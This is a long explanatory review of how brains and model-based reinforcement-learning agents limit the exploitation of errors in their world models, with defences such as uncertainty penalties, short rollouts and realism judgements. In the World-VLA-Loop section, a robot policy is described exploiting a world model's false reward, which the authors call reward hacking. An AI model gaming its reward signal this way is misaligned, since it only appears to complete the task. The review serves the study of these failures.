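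The brain may also respond to uncertainty with caution. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025), 28 people in virtual reality chose whether to approach cues that might bring pain or withdraw from them. The experiment tested whether uncertain outcomes strengthen a Pavlovian fear system, which produces withdrawal automatically, and found that uncertainty influenced people's responses. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how this influence would fade as the person learned what to expect. Such caution would keep an animal away from some overrated options, but also from some good ones it hasn't tried.

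The brain may also compare several models. Someone who gets coffee from a new machine by pressing a flashing button on the left might conclude that the flashing matters or that the position does. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (2025) discusses the idea that the brain runs such models side by side and follows whichever has predicted best. One model might then lack an error that another contains, but the brain would still need real outcomes to learn which to trust.

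These studies used choices and brain scans, and none measured replay. A brain could arbitrate well when choosing and still train its stored values on whatever it happens to replay.

### Telling imagery from perception

An agent that mistakes simulated experience for real experience can corrupt its own model. Suppose it doesn't know how often a passage is open and considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the standard deviation of its belief is 0.29. It then simulates 98 attempts to get through, half of which succeed, and counts them as real. Its estimate is still 50%, but the standard deviation falls almost sixfold, to 0.05, even though the agent has no new evidence about the passage. If it arbitrates by uncertainty, it would then rely on its model more than it should.

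Reality monitoring could prevent this. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* describes an early demonstration that people do it imperfectly. The psychologist Perky asked people to describe objects while she dimly projected pictures of those objects, and they mistook the real pictures for their own mental images.

People can usually tell what they imagine from what they perceive. One explanation is that the brain keeps track of its intention to imagine and discounts the resulting signal. Another is that it relies on the signal's strength, since imagined signals are generally weaker. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, tested these explanations with a single trial per participant, because people who do many trials soon learn that some of the pictures are real. They found that imagined and perceived signals mix, and that people judge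 whether the combined signal is real by its strength.

In the simplest version, a person judges something to be real if

perceived signal + imagined signal > threshold.

If the threshold is 1, a faint picture of strength 0.5 would go unnoticed on its own but would seem real to someone also imagining it at strength 0.6. Imagery of strength 1.1 would seem real even without a picture.

In a 2025 brain-imaging study, Dijkstra, Fleming and two co-authors asked people to look for a faint pattern in visual noise while imagining a pattern. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, part of the visual system, predicted whether people judged a pattern to be real, even when none was present. The anterior insula, a region deeper in the brain, also became more active when they judged a pattern to be real.

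These experiments tested deliberate visual imagery in awake people. They did not measure replay, which is a burst of activity that may never reach awareness. It is unknown whether the brain labels replay as internally generated or, if it does, whether it uses anything like a strength threshold.

The flickers in Zhou, Sibille and Dragoi's rats suggest that timing could serve as a label. Activity representing the track the rat was on dominated near the troughs of the theta rhythm, while activity representing the absent route appeared mostly near the peaks. Another brain area that received both could in principle use this timing to tell them apart, but the researchers did not measure whether any area does.

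Even perfect reality monitoring would leave much of the problem, because it identifies where an experience came from, not whether it is accurate. The people who imagined pleasant and unpleasant scenes with their acquaintances knew that the scenes were imaginary, and their preferences changed anyway. Similarly, an agent can know that it only simulated the shortcut from B to C and still store a high value for it. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that the kind of separation the brain needs between imagination and reality depends on how imagination guides behaviour. An agent that learns from its simulations has to keep them out of its record of the world without ignoring them.

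*The Generative Adversarial Brain* proposes that a mechanism for telling real experiences from imagined ones also helps the brain learn, as in artificial networks where one part generates examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. This would make simulations more realistic, but they could still be wrong. For example, a simulated path through an open doorway can look plausible even if someone has since locked the door.

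### Waking, sleep and acetylcholine

The brain could also keep simulated experience apart from real experience by processing the two at different times. Michael Hasselmo proposed in 1999 that acetylcholine, a chemical that changes how neurons respond to one another, helps do this. Its level is high during active waking, which weakens the connections that carry stored patterns and favours input from the senses. In deep non-REM sleep the level falls, and stored patterns can spread from the hippocampus to the cortex. Gais and Born tested this in 2004 by giving sleeping people a drug that kept acetylcholine high. The drug blocked the usual benefit of deep sleep for remembering pairs of words.

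The two modes resemble the division of labour in Dyna, where simulated moves don't change the model. If the brain worked the same way, replay could spread existing errors but not add new ones to the map. In the detour experiment, though, firing sequences in the sleep after the detours predicted the lasting changes in the map better than sequences from the first sleep session did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that sleep may help to change the map.

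Acetylcholine is high again in REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur. Shin, Satchell and colleagues (2026) recorded the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of rodents that had recently learned a spatial task (*REM sleep prefrontal high-frequency oscillation chains mediate distinct cortical – hippocampal reactivation patterns*). In non-REM sleep, large groups of prefrontal cells became active together in bursts, while in REM sleep, smaller groups became active one after another and the surrounding activity was low. A simulated network reproduced both patterns when it included the effects of acetylcholine.

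This evidence is closer to replay than the work on arbitration or imagery is, because it concerns the reactivation of waking activity. But the researchers did not test whether one sleep stage rejects false content better than another, and a change in how signals travel could pass on a wrong path as easily as a right one.

A more direct protection would be to learn less from each simulated event than from each real one. Suppose an action is worth 0 in reality but 1 in the model, and the agent simulates it ten times for every real attempt. If real and simulated events have the same small learning rate, the stored value settles near 0.9. If the rate for simulated events is a tenth as high, it settles near 0.5. More frequent replay can offset the benefit of the lower rate.

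No study has measured these two rates side by side for replay. Replay may produce strong learning, because it shortens the time between events. Two place cells that fire a second apart during a run fire about 50 milliseconds apart in a replay 20 times as fast, and many connections between neurons strengthen only when the cells fire within tens of milliseconds of each other.

Experiments on people suggest that replay may affect some decisions more than others. Nalluru and colleagues describe studies in which researchers used sensory cues during waking rest to encourage the reactivation of certain memories. Participants then became more accurate at inferring the value of an outcome, but choices that drew directly on past experience did not change. This could be because the brain gives simulated events less influence when it already has real experience to use, or, more simply, because replay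 had more to contribute to the inferences.

### How many paths does an animal simulate before it chooses?

Comparing only a few options weakens the selection effect. Rats seem to simulate very few, although nobody has counted them directly. The detour experiment allows a rough estimate. In the four rats with enough data, the researchers detected about 7,400 to 14,800 candidate replay events over about eight hours of sleep sessions, or one every two to four seconds.

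If ripples are about as frequent at a choice point, a rat that waits ten seconds has between two and five. Wu and Wei estimate that 45% of waking ripples have a clear sequence, so one or two of these would replay a path. This is consistent with the eight-arm task, where rats replayed the arm they were about to choose less than once per trial. Some pauses in the barrier maze contained three or more replays, so the number varies with the task.

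The Doom agent's training used 1,024 simulated games in a single round. The selection effect is almost four times as large among a thousand equally good options as among three.

Counting replays may underestimate how much a rat searches, though. A running rat produces several theta sweeps a second, so a two-second approach to a junction could contain more than a dozen. Most of these sweeps point in a few similar directions and extend only a short way ahead, so a dozen sweeps add fewer than a dozen new options. And if the prefrontal cortex can settle on a whole route at once, a rat might compare many routes without replaying any.

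Sleep allows a much longer search. Wu and Wei found a clear sequence in 15% of candidate events during sleep after a task. If the same share held in the detour experiment, each rat replayed roughly 1,100 to 2,200 paths over the day, about as many as in one or two rounds of the Doom agent's training. A few simulations before each choice would offer little protection if errors had already built up in stored values during sleep. However, many of these replays probably repeated the same paths, and no one knows whether the brain ranks them and keeps the best.

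Daw and colleagues describe another way to limit search, by reducing its depth. The brain could simulate a few steps and then use a stored value for the rest of the path. At each step, it would weigh the effort of searching further against the expected gain in accuracy. This would avoid the errors of long predictions, but the stored value would still have to be accurate.

### Protection or side effect?

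All of these features have other explanations, none of which requires that model exploitation was ever a problem for animals. Searching takes time and energy, as Daw and colleagues point out, and an animal that deliberates too long may lose its food or be eaten. Low acetylcholine in deep sleep helps preserve memories. Reality monitoring stops people from acting on things that aren't there.

A limit on search could protect an animal from errors in its model without having evolved for that purpose, but the reason it evolved affects when it protects the animal. If it evolved to save time and energy, it should loosen whenever the animal has spare time and plenty of food, even if the model is poor. If it evolved to protect against model errors, the animal should search less wherever its model is unreliable, however much time it has. Kim and colleagues' participants did rely less on their models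 when a complex task became unpredictable, but planning in that condition also took more effort and brought less benefit.

A more basic problem is that no experiment has shown animals searching hard enough to exploit flaws in their models, so the rarity of exploitation in animals is weak evidence that anything prevents it. The Doom agent might also have looked safe if its training had stopped after a few simulated games.

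To tell whether the brain has a safeguard against errors in its model or simply searches too little to be misled by them, researchers would have to give animals a model with a known error and vary how much they simulate. In the eight-arm task, the rats' waiting time varied, but they had no reason to overrate any route. If there were such a route, and rats chose it more often after longer waits with more replay, their usual brief search would be protecting them. If longer waits made no difference, something else would have to be protecting them, or they might not be using replay to choose at all.

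## How do artificial agents limit exploitation of their world models?

Artificial agents search their models much harder than animals seem to, so researchers have built in defences against model errors. The older defences keep the agent close to its real data or lower the predicted reward where the model is unreliable. Some recent methods correct the model itself.

### The Dreamer loop

The Dreamer agents use a modern version of Sutton's Dyna loop. Their world model is a neural network rather than a table, and it compresses observations into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises what the agent has seen. *Perception into Imagination* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds on DreamerV3, a version that keeps acting in its environment while it learns.

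1. **Collect data.** The agent acts with its current policy and stores its observations, actions and rewards.
2. **Fit the model.** From stored sequences, the world model learns to predict the next latent state, the reward, and whether the episode will continue.
3. **Imagine.** The program picks real moments from the store and runs the model forward a short way from each, with the policy choosing the actions.
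4. **Train the value function and policy.** The value function learns to predict the returns of these rollouts, and the policy learns to choose actions that raise them.
5. **Act again.** The new policy collects more data, and the loop repeats.

In its simplest form, the predicted return of a rollout with H steps is

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_H + γᴴV(s_H),

where each r̂ is a predicted reward and V(s_H) is the value function's estimate of everything after the last simulated state. Errors can enter through any part of this sum. The latent state may leave out a detail that matters, the model may predict the wrong next state or reward, and the value function may misjudge the state where the rollout stops.

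As in Dyna, fresh data corrects the model errors that the policy runs into, and new rollouts then lower the values that depended on those errors. The model keeps its errors about routes the policy never tries.

Fresh data may also fail to correct errors that arise only during imagination. Li and colleagues gave a Dreamer agent a memory of where landmarks were, such as "the target is ahead and to the left". In one version, this reading stayed fixed throughout each imagined rollout, even as the simulated agent moved. When the reward predictor also used the fixed reading, the agent's average score in one maze fell from 18.5 to 3.4, despite two million steps of real experience. When the reading changed with each simulated movement, the agent scored 21.8. The low score was probably because the reward predictor learned from up-to-date readings in real experience but received outdated ones in imagination.

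### Dreamer 4 and recorded data

Collecting new data can be unsafe when the agent is a partly trained robot. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained a newer version, Dreamer 4, without letting it act in its environment. It learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The hardest task was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

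The world model first learned to predict the video from the players' actions. The researchers then added outputs that imitated the players and predicted rewards. In the last phase, the policy trained on rollouts that started from recorded moments. The world model was now fixed, so the policy could keep exploiting any error in it.

Several parts of the design reduce this danger. The researchers kept a copy of the policy that imitated the players and penalised the new policy for departing from it. At each state, the penalty is proportional to

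Σₐ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s) / π_copy(a|s)].

If the new policy always takes an action that the copy takes half the time, this sum is 0.69, and it rises to 4.6 if the copy takes that action only once in a hundred times. The policy can still learn something new, but an action the copy rarely takes has to bring enough benefit to outweigh the penalty.

The policy update also uses only whether an imagined outcome was better or worse than expected, not by how much, so a hugely overrated outcome counts no more than a slightly overrated one. The researchers trained the model's predictions on a uniform sample of play rather than on successful sequences, because a model trained mostly on successes tends to predict too many of them. They also prevented the task description from directly influencing these predictions.

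A short effective horizon may also limit exploitation. Dreamer 4's discount factor of 0.997 gives it a horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. It can still attempt a 20-minute task because the researchers guide it through a fixed sequence of smaller tasks, such as making tools.

In 1,000 games of one hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to find diamonds without any practice in the game. It did better than the policy that only imitated players, so what it learned in imagination carried over to the real game. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effects of the rest of the design.

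People playing inside the model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, but inventory items sometimes changed, and the simulation stayed consistent for only about 9.6 seconds. In the original Dreamer loop, acting in the game could expose such errors, but Hafner and colleagues' agent had to rely on staying close to human play.

### Short rollouts from real states

Before Dreamer 4, Michael Janner and colleagues used short rollouts from real states in their 2019 method, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO). MBPO starts rollouts from any point in the real data, not just the beginning of an episode, and trains a model-free learner on a mixture of real and simulated steps (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*).

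If each simulated step has a 1% chance of a serious error, a five-step rollout has a 95% chance of avoiding one, but a 1,000-step rollout has only a 0.004% chance. Starting short rollouts from many real states lets the agent practise late parts of a task without simulating the earlier parts.

Short rollouts do not shorten the agent's effective horizon, because the value function estimates all the reward after a rollout ends. They therefore make the agent safer only if that estimate is accurate.

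### Measuring and penalising uncertainty

An agent can also try to detect where its model is unreliable. The usual method is to train an ensemble, which is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where there is plenty of data and differ where there is little. If network i predicts an average outcome μᵢ(s,a) for action a in state s, the estimated uncertainty is

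U(s,a) = standard deviation of μ₁(s,a), …, μ_N(s,a).

This measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, rather than risk. Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble on data from only one of two levers. Its uncertainty was about ten times as large for the other lever.

In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues used an uncertainty estimate to lower predicted rewards in a method called MOPO. It learns offline, meaning from a fixed set of data without further contact with the environment. Its rule is

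r̃(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − λu(s,a),

where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a model of the six-square maze is missing the wall between B and C, and u is 0.5 for moving right from B and zero for every other move. The shortcut from A appears to be worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.5λ), while the real route is worth 0.73. With λ = 0.2, the shortcut still looks better, at 0.81. With λ = 1, it falls to 0.45 and the agent takes the real route. But the agent would also take this longer route if the passage were really open. If all the networks wrongly predicted an open passage, u would be zero and no value of λ would make the shortcut look worse.

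MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues published the same year, uses an uncertainty threshold instead. When uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the simulation moves the agent to an artificial state with a low reward and no exit. The agent therefore cannot collect any reward that the model predicts beyond the threshold, whereas in MOPO a large enough false reward can outweigh the penalty. However, a small difference in estimated uncertainty can determine whether a whole region is available to the agent.

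Newer methods do better than MOPO on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for simulated robots, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. In Ni and colleagues' comparison on 12 datasets of walking, running and hopping, MOPO averages 70.3. The best method, VIPO, which is also cautious and uses a learned model, averages 83.6.

### States whose values are never trained

Agents can fail even when their world model has no errors. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this when they tested the idea that penalties for uncertainty work by keeping agents away from model errors. They replaced the learned model with the true rules of the simulated environment, and many agents failed, although they should have done at least as well as before if model errors were the only problem. The table gives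 scores for three simulated robots trained on medium-quality data. MOBILE penalises uncertainty, and RAVL is the remedy that Sims and colleagues proposed.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

A perfect model has no uncertainty to penalize, so methods that differ only in their uncertainty penalty become identical. Their scores then collapsed on the hopper and walker tasks but were largely unaffected on the half-cheetah task.

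Short rollouts from a fixed set of starting states caused the problem. Some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, can appear only at the last step of a rollout. The agent uses their values to update the values of earlier states, but it never tries an action from them, so it never updates their own values.

This can happen even with a perfect model, as the maze shows. Suppose the recorded data contain only squares A, B and D, and every rollout lasts one step. Moving right from D leads to E, but no rollout starts at E, so no training step corrects E's value. If the value network gives E a value of 5, the agent calculates a value of 4.5 for D and 4.05 for A, although no state in this maze is worth more than 1. Because one network estimates every value, raising D's value can also raise E's, which then raises D's again.

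Sims and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simple two-dimensional environment. The agent's performance improved at first, but then it began heading for edge-of-reach states and ignoring the real reward. The agent learned the task when the researchers supplied correct values for those states, which meant correcting only 0.4% of states during training.

They also found evidence against model exploitation in one of the standard tasks. The agent's value estimates grew so large that the world model would have had to predict false rewards of around 100 million to explain them. Its predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones. In such a case, the agent is exploiting errors in its value function, not its world model.

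Uncertainty penalties had helped partly by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the recorded data, where the model is also uncertain, so a penalty meant for model errors discouraged the agent from going there. RAVL deals with the values directly. It trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate for the next state:

Qₙ(s,a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′,π(s′)).

If three value functions estimate E's value as 5, 2 and 0.4, the update for D uses 0.4. That estimate is too low, but using it stops the high one from spreading. With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 on the 12 D4RL datasets. Sims and colleagues point out that models for these tasks are already very accurate, so a less predictable environment might need protection from both kinds of error.

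An agent that keeps collecting data should have less trouble with edge-of-reach states, because once it visits one, that state joins its stored data and a new rollout can start from it. Dreamer 4 cannot add states this way, but its penalty for departing from human play should keep it closer to states whose values it has trained.

### Longer rollouts without a penalty

The edge-of-reach problem weakens the case for very short rollouts. In the predicted return, the value estimate at the end of an H-step rollout has a weight of γᴴ. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.08 after 256. A longer rollout therefore depends less on the value function and more on the model. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) notes that short rollouts let biased value estimates build up over a long task, but that rollouts can't be too long either.

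Ni and colleagues' agent, NEUBAY, uses long rollouts and no uncertainty penalty. It trains 100 networks and uses one for each rollout, so the policy practises in many possible versions of the world. The policy also has a memory, which lets it adapt when it finds out which version it is in. A rollout stops when uncertainty exceeds the highest level in the recorded data but, unlike in MOReL, the agent receives no penalty for this.

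In most tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps, a quarter of NEUBAY's rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. When the researchers lowered the threshold so that rollouts stopped sooner, the average score on the 12 datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and estimated values rose far above what the agent achieved. The long rollouts also required limiting the size of the numbers inside the network. Without this limit, predicted states in one task grew rapidly after about ten steps.

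NEUBAY set a new best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, though only three of these improvements were statistically significant. It did poorly when a simulated four-legged robot had to cross mazes, averaging 28.8 against 64.9 for the best model-based method. Long rollouts are therefore useful only where the model stays accurate for long enough.

These scores also depend on information that an offline agent should not have. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing the finished policy in the true environment, which is common practice. The Doom agent's temperature setting had the same weakness. Someone who could not safely test a robot would have to choose these settings some other way and might get worse results.

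### Correcting the model with new data

More data should make a model more accurate, but sometimes only slowly. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor and colleagues found that in a synthetic environment, the average squared error fell in proportion to N^−0.96 for rewards and N^−0.11 for next states, where N is the number of examples. At these rates, halving the reward error takes about twice as much data, while halving the next-state error takes about 545 times as much. The researchers suggest that the rates differ because a reward is one number and a state is many. The exact rates depend on the environment and the network.

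Their limit on the gap between predicted and real returns suggests another way to reduce the harm from a given error. For an error of at most ε_rew in each reward and ε_dyn in each next state, the gap is at most

ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))].

The three L terms measure how much the next state (L_f), the reward (L_r) and the policy's action (L_π) can change when their inputs change slightly. The formula applies only when γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. With γ = 0.9, L_r = L_π = 1 and L_f = 0.5, the formula multiplies the error about next states by 180. Lowering L_f to 0.25 reduces this factor to about 33.

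A latent state in which the world changes more smoothly could therefore reduce the damage, but it could also make predictions less accurate, for example by blurring the difference between just missing an object and grasping it. Timor and colleagues also used the limit to derive a formula for dividing a budget between reward data and next-state data. In one set of tests, with worst-case values for the L terms, the formula overestimated the best ratio of next-state data to reward data by a median factor of about 2,000.

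The choice of data may matter more than the amount. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm's policy inside a video world model, then used the arm's real attempts to improve that world model. The policy was a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The world model predicted the next video frames and whether the robot had succeeded.

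Video models often show a robot succeeding when it has narrowly missed. One research team therefore trained its model on near misses as well as successes. When tested on recordings of real robots, the model's predicted videos showed the correct outcome, success or failure, 90% of the time. Without near misses in the training data, that figure fell to 54%, little better than guessing.

The team then repeated a cycle of training the policy in the model, testing it on the real robot and retraining the model with the new attempts. The table shows the share of real attempts that succeeded.

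| Task | Before training in the model | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

After the first round, the policy for the cube task sometimes moved the gripper in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. The model had not learned what this movement would do and wrongly rewarded it. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is also model exploitation, because the policy did well only according to the model's incorrect prediction. After the researchers added real examples of the movement and retrained the model, the next policy pushed more precisely.

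Each round of policy training started again from the original policy, so longer training does not explain the second policy's improvement. But the success rates come from 30 attempts per task, and the second round added only four successes on each, which could be due to chance. The corrected movement is more direct evidence that the new data fixed an error that the policy had exploited.

The method is still limited by how far its video model can simulate. Liu and colleagues found that the video became too blurry for longer tasks after about 300 frames. Real attempts can show where the model is wrong, but they do not remove this limit.

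### Repairing the model with judgements of realism

People can often see that a simulated event is impossible without knowing how to perform the task. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses this kind of judgement to correct a world model. A person would compare two short simulations and choose the more physically realistic one, and the model would learn to make events like those in the chosen simulation more likely.

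The comparison has to be about realism rather than success. If people are asked which of two robots solves a maze better, they may choose the one that passes through a wall, because it arrives sooner, and training on that answer would reinforce the error. They would reject that robot if asked which movement is possible.

For two simulations σ₀ and σ₁, the method calculates the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each, written ℓ(σ₀) and ℓ(σ₁). The predicted chance that a person will find σ₀ more realistic is

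P(σ₀ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp[ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀)]).

Suppose the maze model gives a probability of 0.8 to passing through the wall from B and 0.2 to staying in place. It then predicts a 20% chance that a person will prefer staying. If the person does prefer staying, training raises its probability and lowers the probability of passing through.

Each comparison contains little information. In small test environments, a model trained from scratch needed around a million comparisons to reach an error similar to that of a model trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW needs fewer because it starts with a trained model and collects comparisons mostly on states where an ensemble's predictions disagree. It then updates the model, measures the disagreement again and collects more comparisons on the states that remain uncertain.

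With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of labels for states chosen uniformly at random raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the model, while labeling random states made it slightly worse. The researchers suggest that labeling random states can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

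In these tests, a synthetic oracle, a program with access to the true rules, supplied the labels in place of people and made no mistakes. People would mislabel some cases and might miss subtle errors.

The researchers also measured the model's accuracy, not the return that a policy trained in it achieves in the real maze. Greater accuracy does not guarantee a better policy, because a single missing wall can mislead an agent. If each of the 100 squares in a maze had four possible moves, a model with 97.2% accuracy would still predict about 11 of the 400 moves wrongly. To test whether RENEW reduces exploitation, Bhamidipaty and colleagues would need to train policies in the original and repaired models and compare them in the real maze.

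### The costs of each defence

Pessimism can stop an agent from discovering a better option. In Ni and colleagues' experiment with two levers, the known lever gave a reward half the time, and a strong uncertainty penalty made the agent choose it on every pull. Over 100 pulls, the agent would earn about 50 rewards, even if the other lever would have given 90. If the other lever gave a reward 10% of the time, trying it five times would lose the agent only about two rewards.

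The best amount of caution depends on the data, and an agent cannot tell from uncertainty alone whether an unfamiliar action will turn out well or badly. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY nearly doubled its score on one dataset for the hopping robot, from 54.2 to 105.8. But on four maze tasks where it had made some progress, even a small penalty cut its average score from 43.2 to 5.0.

Fresh data can answer that question, but the mistakes an agent makes while collecting it have real consequences. A robot arm can drop a cup many times, while a car or a medical system may cause serious harm the first time it tests a wrong prediction. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving. This model error was dangerous, but it isn't evidence that the car's planner had searched for a flaw to exploit. People can avoid this danger by judging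 the realism of simulated events instead, but they may miss errors that look plausible.

Uncertainty estimates can be wrong, and a powerful optimizer can exploit their errors. Suppose an agent searches 1,000 of the equally worthless policies that illustrated the selection effect, and an ensemble correctly rules out 99% of them. The best of the remaining 10 will appear to be worth 1.54 on average. If the agent searches 100,000 policies and the ensemble still rules out 99%, 1,000 will remain and the best will appear to be worth 3.24 on average, because the longer search finds a larger error that the ensemble missed.

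Networks in an ensemble may miss the same error because they learn from the same data and often have the same design. If every open doorway in the data leads to another room, they may all predict that a painted doorway does too. Larger ensembles can help, since NEUBAY's average score was 80.1 with 100 networks and 65.9 with 5, but adding networks does not supply information missing from the data. A related problem appeared in an experiment by Sims and colleagues, whose agent went to states with badly wrong values even though the uncertainty about its world model was zero.

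An agent can limit exploitation by judging its model's predictions by their results as well as by the model's uncertainty. *DreamLedger* (2026) describes a system that records which predictions a robot relies on and whether they come true. The system uses this record and signals from inside the model to decide when the robot should rely on the model again. This could reveal an error that every network in an ensemble shares, but only after the robot has acted on a similar prediction. The system does not change the model, so the robot can learn not to rely on a wrong prediction while the model continues to make it.

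## Which of the brain's checks could protect artificial agents?

Engineers have already built some version of most of the checks that brains may use, so copying one from the brain is worthwhile only if it adds something, such as information from outside the model. The table gives a judgement on each check. Its second column rates only the evidence that brains have the check, because no experiment has tested whether any of these checks prevents model exploitation.

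| Proposed brain check | Evidence in brains | Closest machine counterpart | What it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop replaying when the expected benefit is low | Weak: a threshold in fitted models, with no known circuit | Limits on planning time | Less search, but no new information about errors |
| Simulate few options before a choice | Moderate in rats, from rough counts | Small numbers of rollouts | A weaker selection effect, sometimes with worse performance |
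| Tell imagined experience from real | Good for visual imagery in people, none for replay | Source labels, feasibility scores | Confidence based only on real evidence |
| Rely less on an uncertain model | Moderate, from people's choices | Uncertainty penalties, reliability gates | A fallback that has not learned from the model |
| Correct the map after acting | Good in rats | Dyna-style retraining | Real tests of the most attractive plans |
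| Replay mostly familiar experience | Moderate, since rival theories fit the same data | Short rollouts from real states | Little |
| Learn less from each simulated event | None | A lower learning rate for simulated data | A limit on the harm each false event does |
| Handle real and simulated experience at different times | Moderate, from studies of memory in sleep | Alternating data collection and training | Little |

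### Stopping the search early

An agent could stop simulating when further simulation is unlikely to improve its choice. It would then have fewer chances to find an overrated plan. But if it estimates the improvement with the same model it is searching, an error that makes the benefit look large will keep the search going. It would be safer for the agent to try searches of different lengths and keep to the longest one that still raised its return in the real environment.

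Good performance does not always require a long search. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that matched or beat the strongest existing planners in three simulated domains, using 9 rollouts per decision where the strongest competitor used 9,000. If all options were equally good and the model's errors independent, the option with the highest predicted value would fall short of that prediction by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations of the model's error when chosen from 9 options, compared with 3.8 when chosen from 9,000.

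Other planners already search too little. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, gave a planner the true rules of its environment instead of a learned model. It still pushed a block to its target in only 76.8% of attempts. In 127 of the 139 failures, no candidate plan in either logged search would have reached the goal. Cutting this planner's search further would probably make it fail more often.

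A strong optimizer can also get around a limit on how much it simulates for each decision. If the agent stores what it learns from its simulations, thousands of short searches add up to a long one. A planner could learn during training which changes to a plan raise the predicted return, and then need only a few rollouts to exploit an error in the world model. The limit would have to cover training as well as individual decisions.

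### Keeping simulated and real evidence apart

A program can label every event as real or simulated, which the brain may not do for replay. An agent could then use both kinds of event to update its policy but only real ones to calculate its uncertainty about the world. It would not become more certain that a passage was open by repeatedly simulating a walk through it.

A label does not show whether a simulated event could happen. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, built a separate evaluator to judge this, inspired by the idea that one system in the human brain forms beliefs and another evaluates them. Their evaluator estimates D(s,g), the number of steps the agent needs to get from state s to a target state g. After a real move from s to s′, it applies the rule

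D(s,g) ← 1 + D(s′,g).

The distance from s′ is 0 if s′ is the target and infinite if the episode ends there without reaching it. If the agent can never reach the target, no move brings the distance to 0, so the estimate keeps growing. Training includes targets that the agent's model generated, because an evaluator trained only on places the agent had reached would never learn to reject a target.

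The researchers tested this in mazes where the agent had to avoid lava and collect a sword and a shield before meeting a monster. The agent could not drop either item, so once it had the sword, it could never return to a state without it. About 3% of the targets its model generated were states that could not exist, and about 5% were real states that it could no longer reach. Some planners chain several targets together, and at these rates, a random chain of three would include at least one nonexistent or unreachable target 22% of the time.

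Over 20 training runs, the evaluator made two such planners less likely to pursue impossible targets and better at solving new mazes. It also improved a Dyna agent. The agent skipped an update if the evaluator estimated that the simulated next state had less than a 5% chance of occurring in one step. When the researchers added the evaluator to DreamerV2, an earlier Dreamer agent, it made almost no difference on Atari games after 100,000 steps. They suspect the agent's latent states were still changing too much for the evaluator to learn from them, but lacked the computing power for longer runs.

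*HaWMPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots, scoring simulated experience for signs of hallucination and using the score when it trains the policy.

An optimizer could defeat such an evaluator with events that are possible but unlikely. Suppose a jump succeeds 6% of the time and the model predicts that it always succeeds. The Dyna agent's evaluator would accept the simulated landing, because 6% is above its threshold, and the agent would learn to jump. The evaluator also makes errors, so a long enough search may find a target that both it and the model get wrong. Raising the threshold would catch more errors, but *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a strict threshold also discards useful imagined experience.

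### Handing control to something else

When its model is unreliable, an agent could fall back on a policy that does not depend on the model. Dyna's stored values are a poor fallback because the agent trains them on simulations from the same model. The agent could instead keep a second policy trained only on real data. No one knows whether the brain has an equivalent, although habits that do not depend on the hippocampus might serve this purpose.

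Gao and colleagues' system, IMWM, includes a gate of this general kind. The system combines a world model with an "intuition model", which has learned from demonstrations to recognise promising actions. Before the planner searches, the gate retrieves an action from a similar demonstration and checks whether the intuition model scores it well above random actions. If not, the planner uses the world model alone. The full system succeeded at the block task 94.7% of the time, compared with 66.2% for planning with the world model alone.

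IMWM's gate therefore falls back on the world model, but protecting against exploitation would require falling back on something else. The gate's timing would still help, because it decides before the search begins, so an attractive plan cannot influence it. A protective version could check how well the model had predicted recent real events and, if those predictions were poor, hand control to the policy trained on real data.

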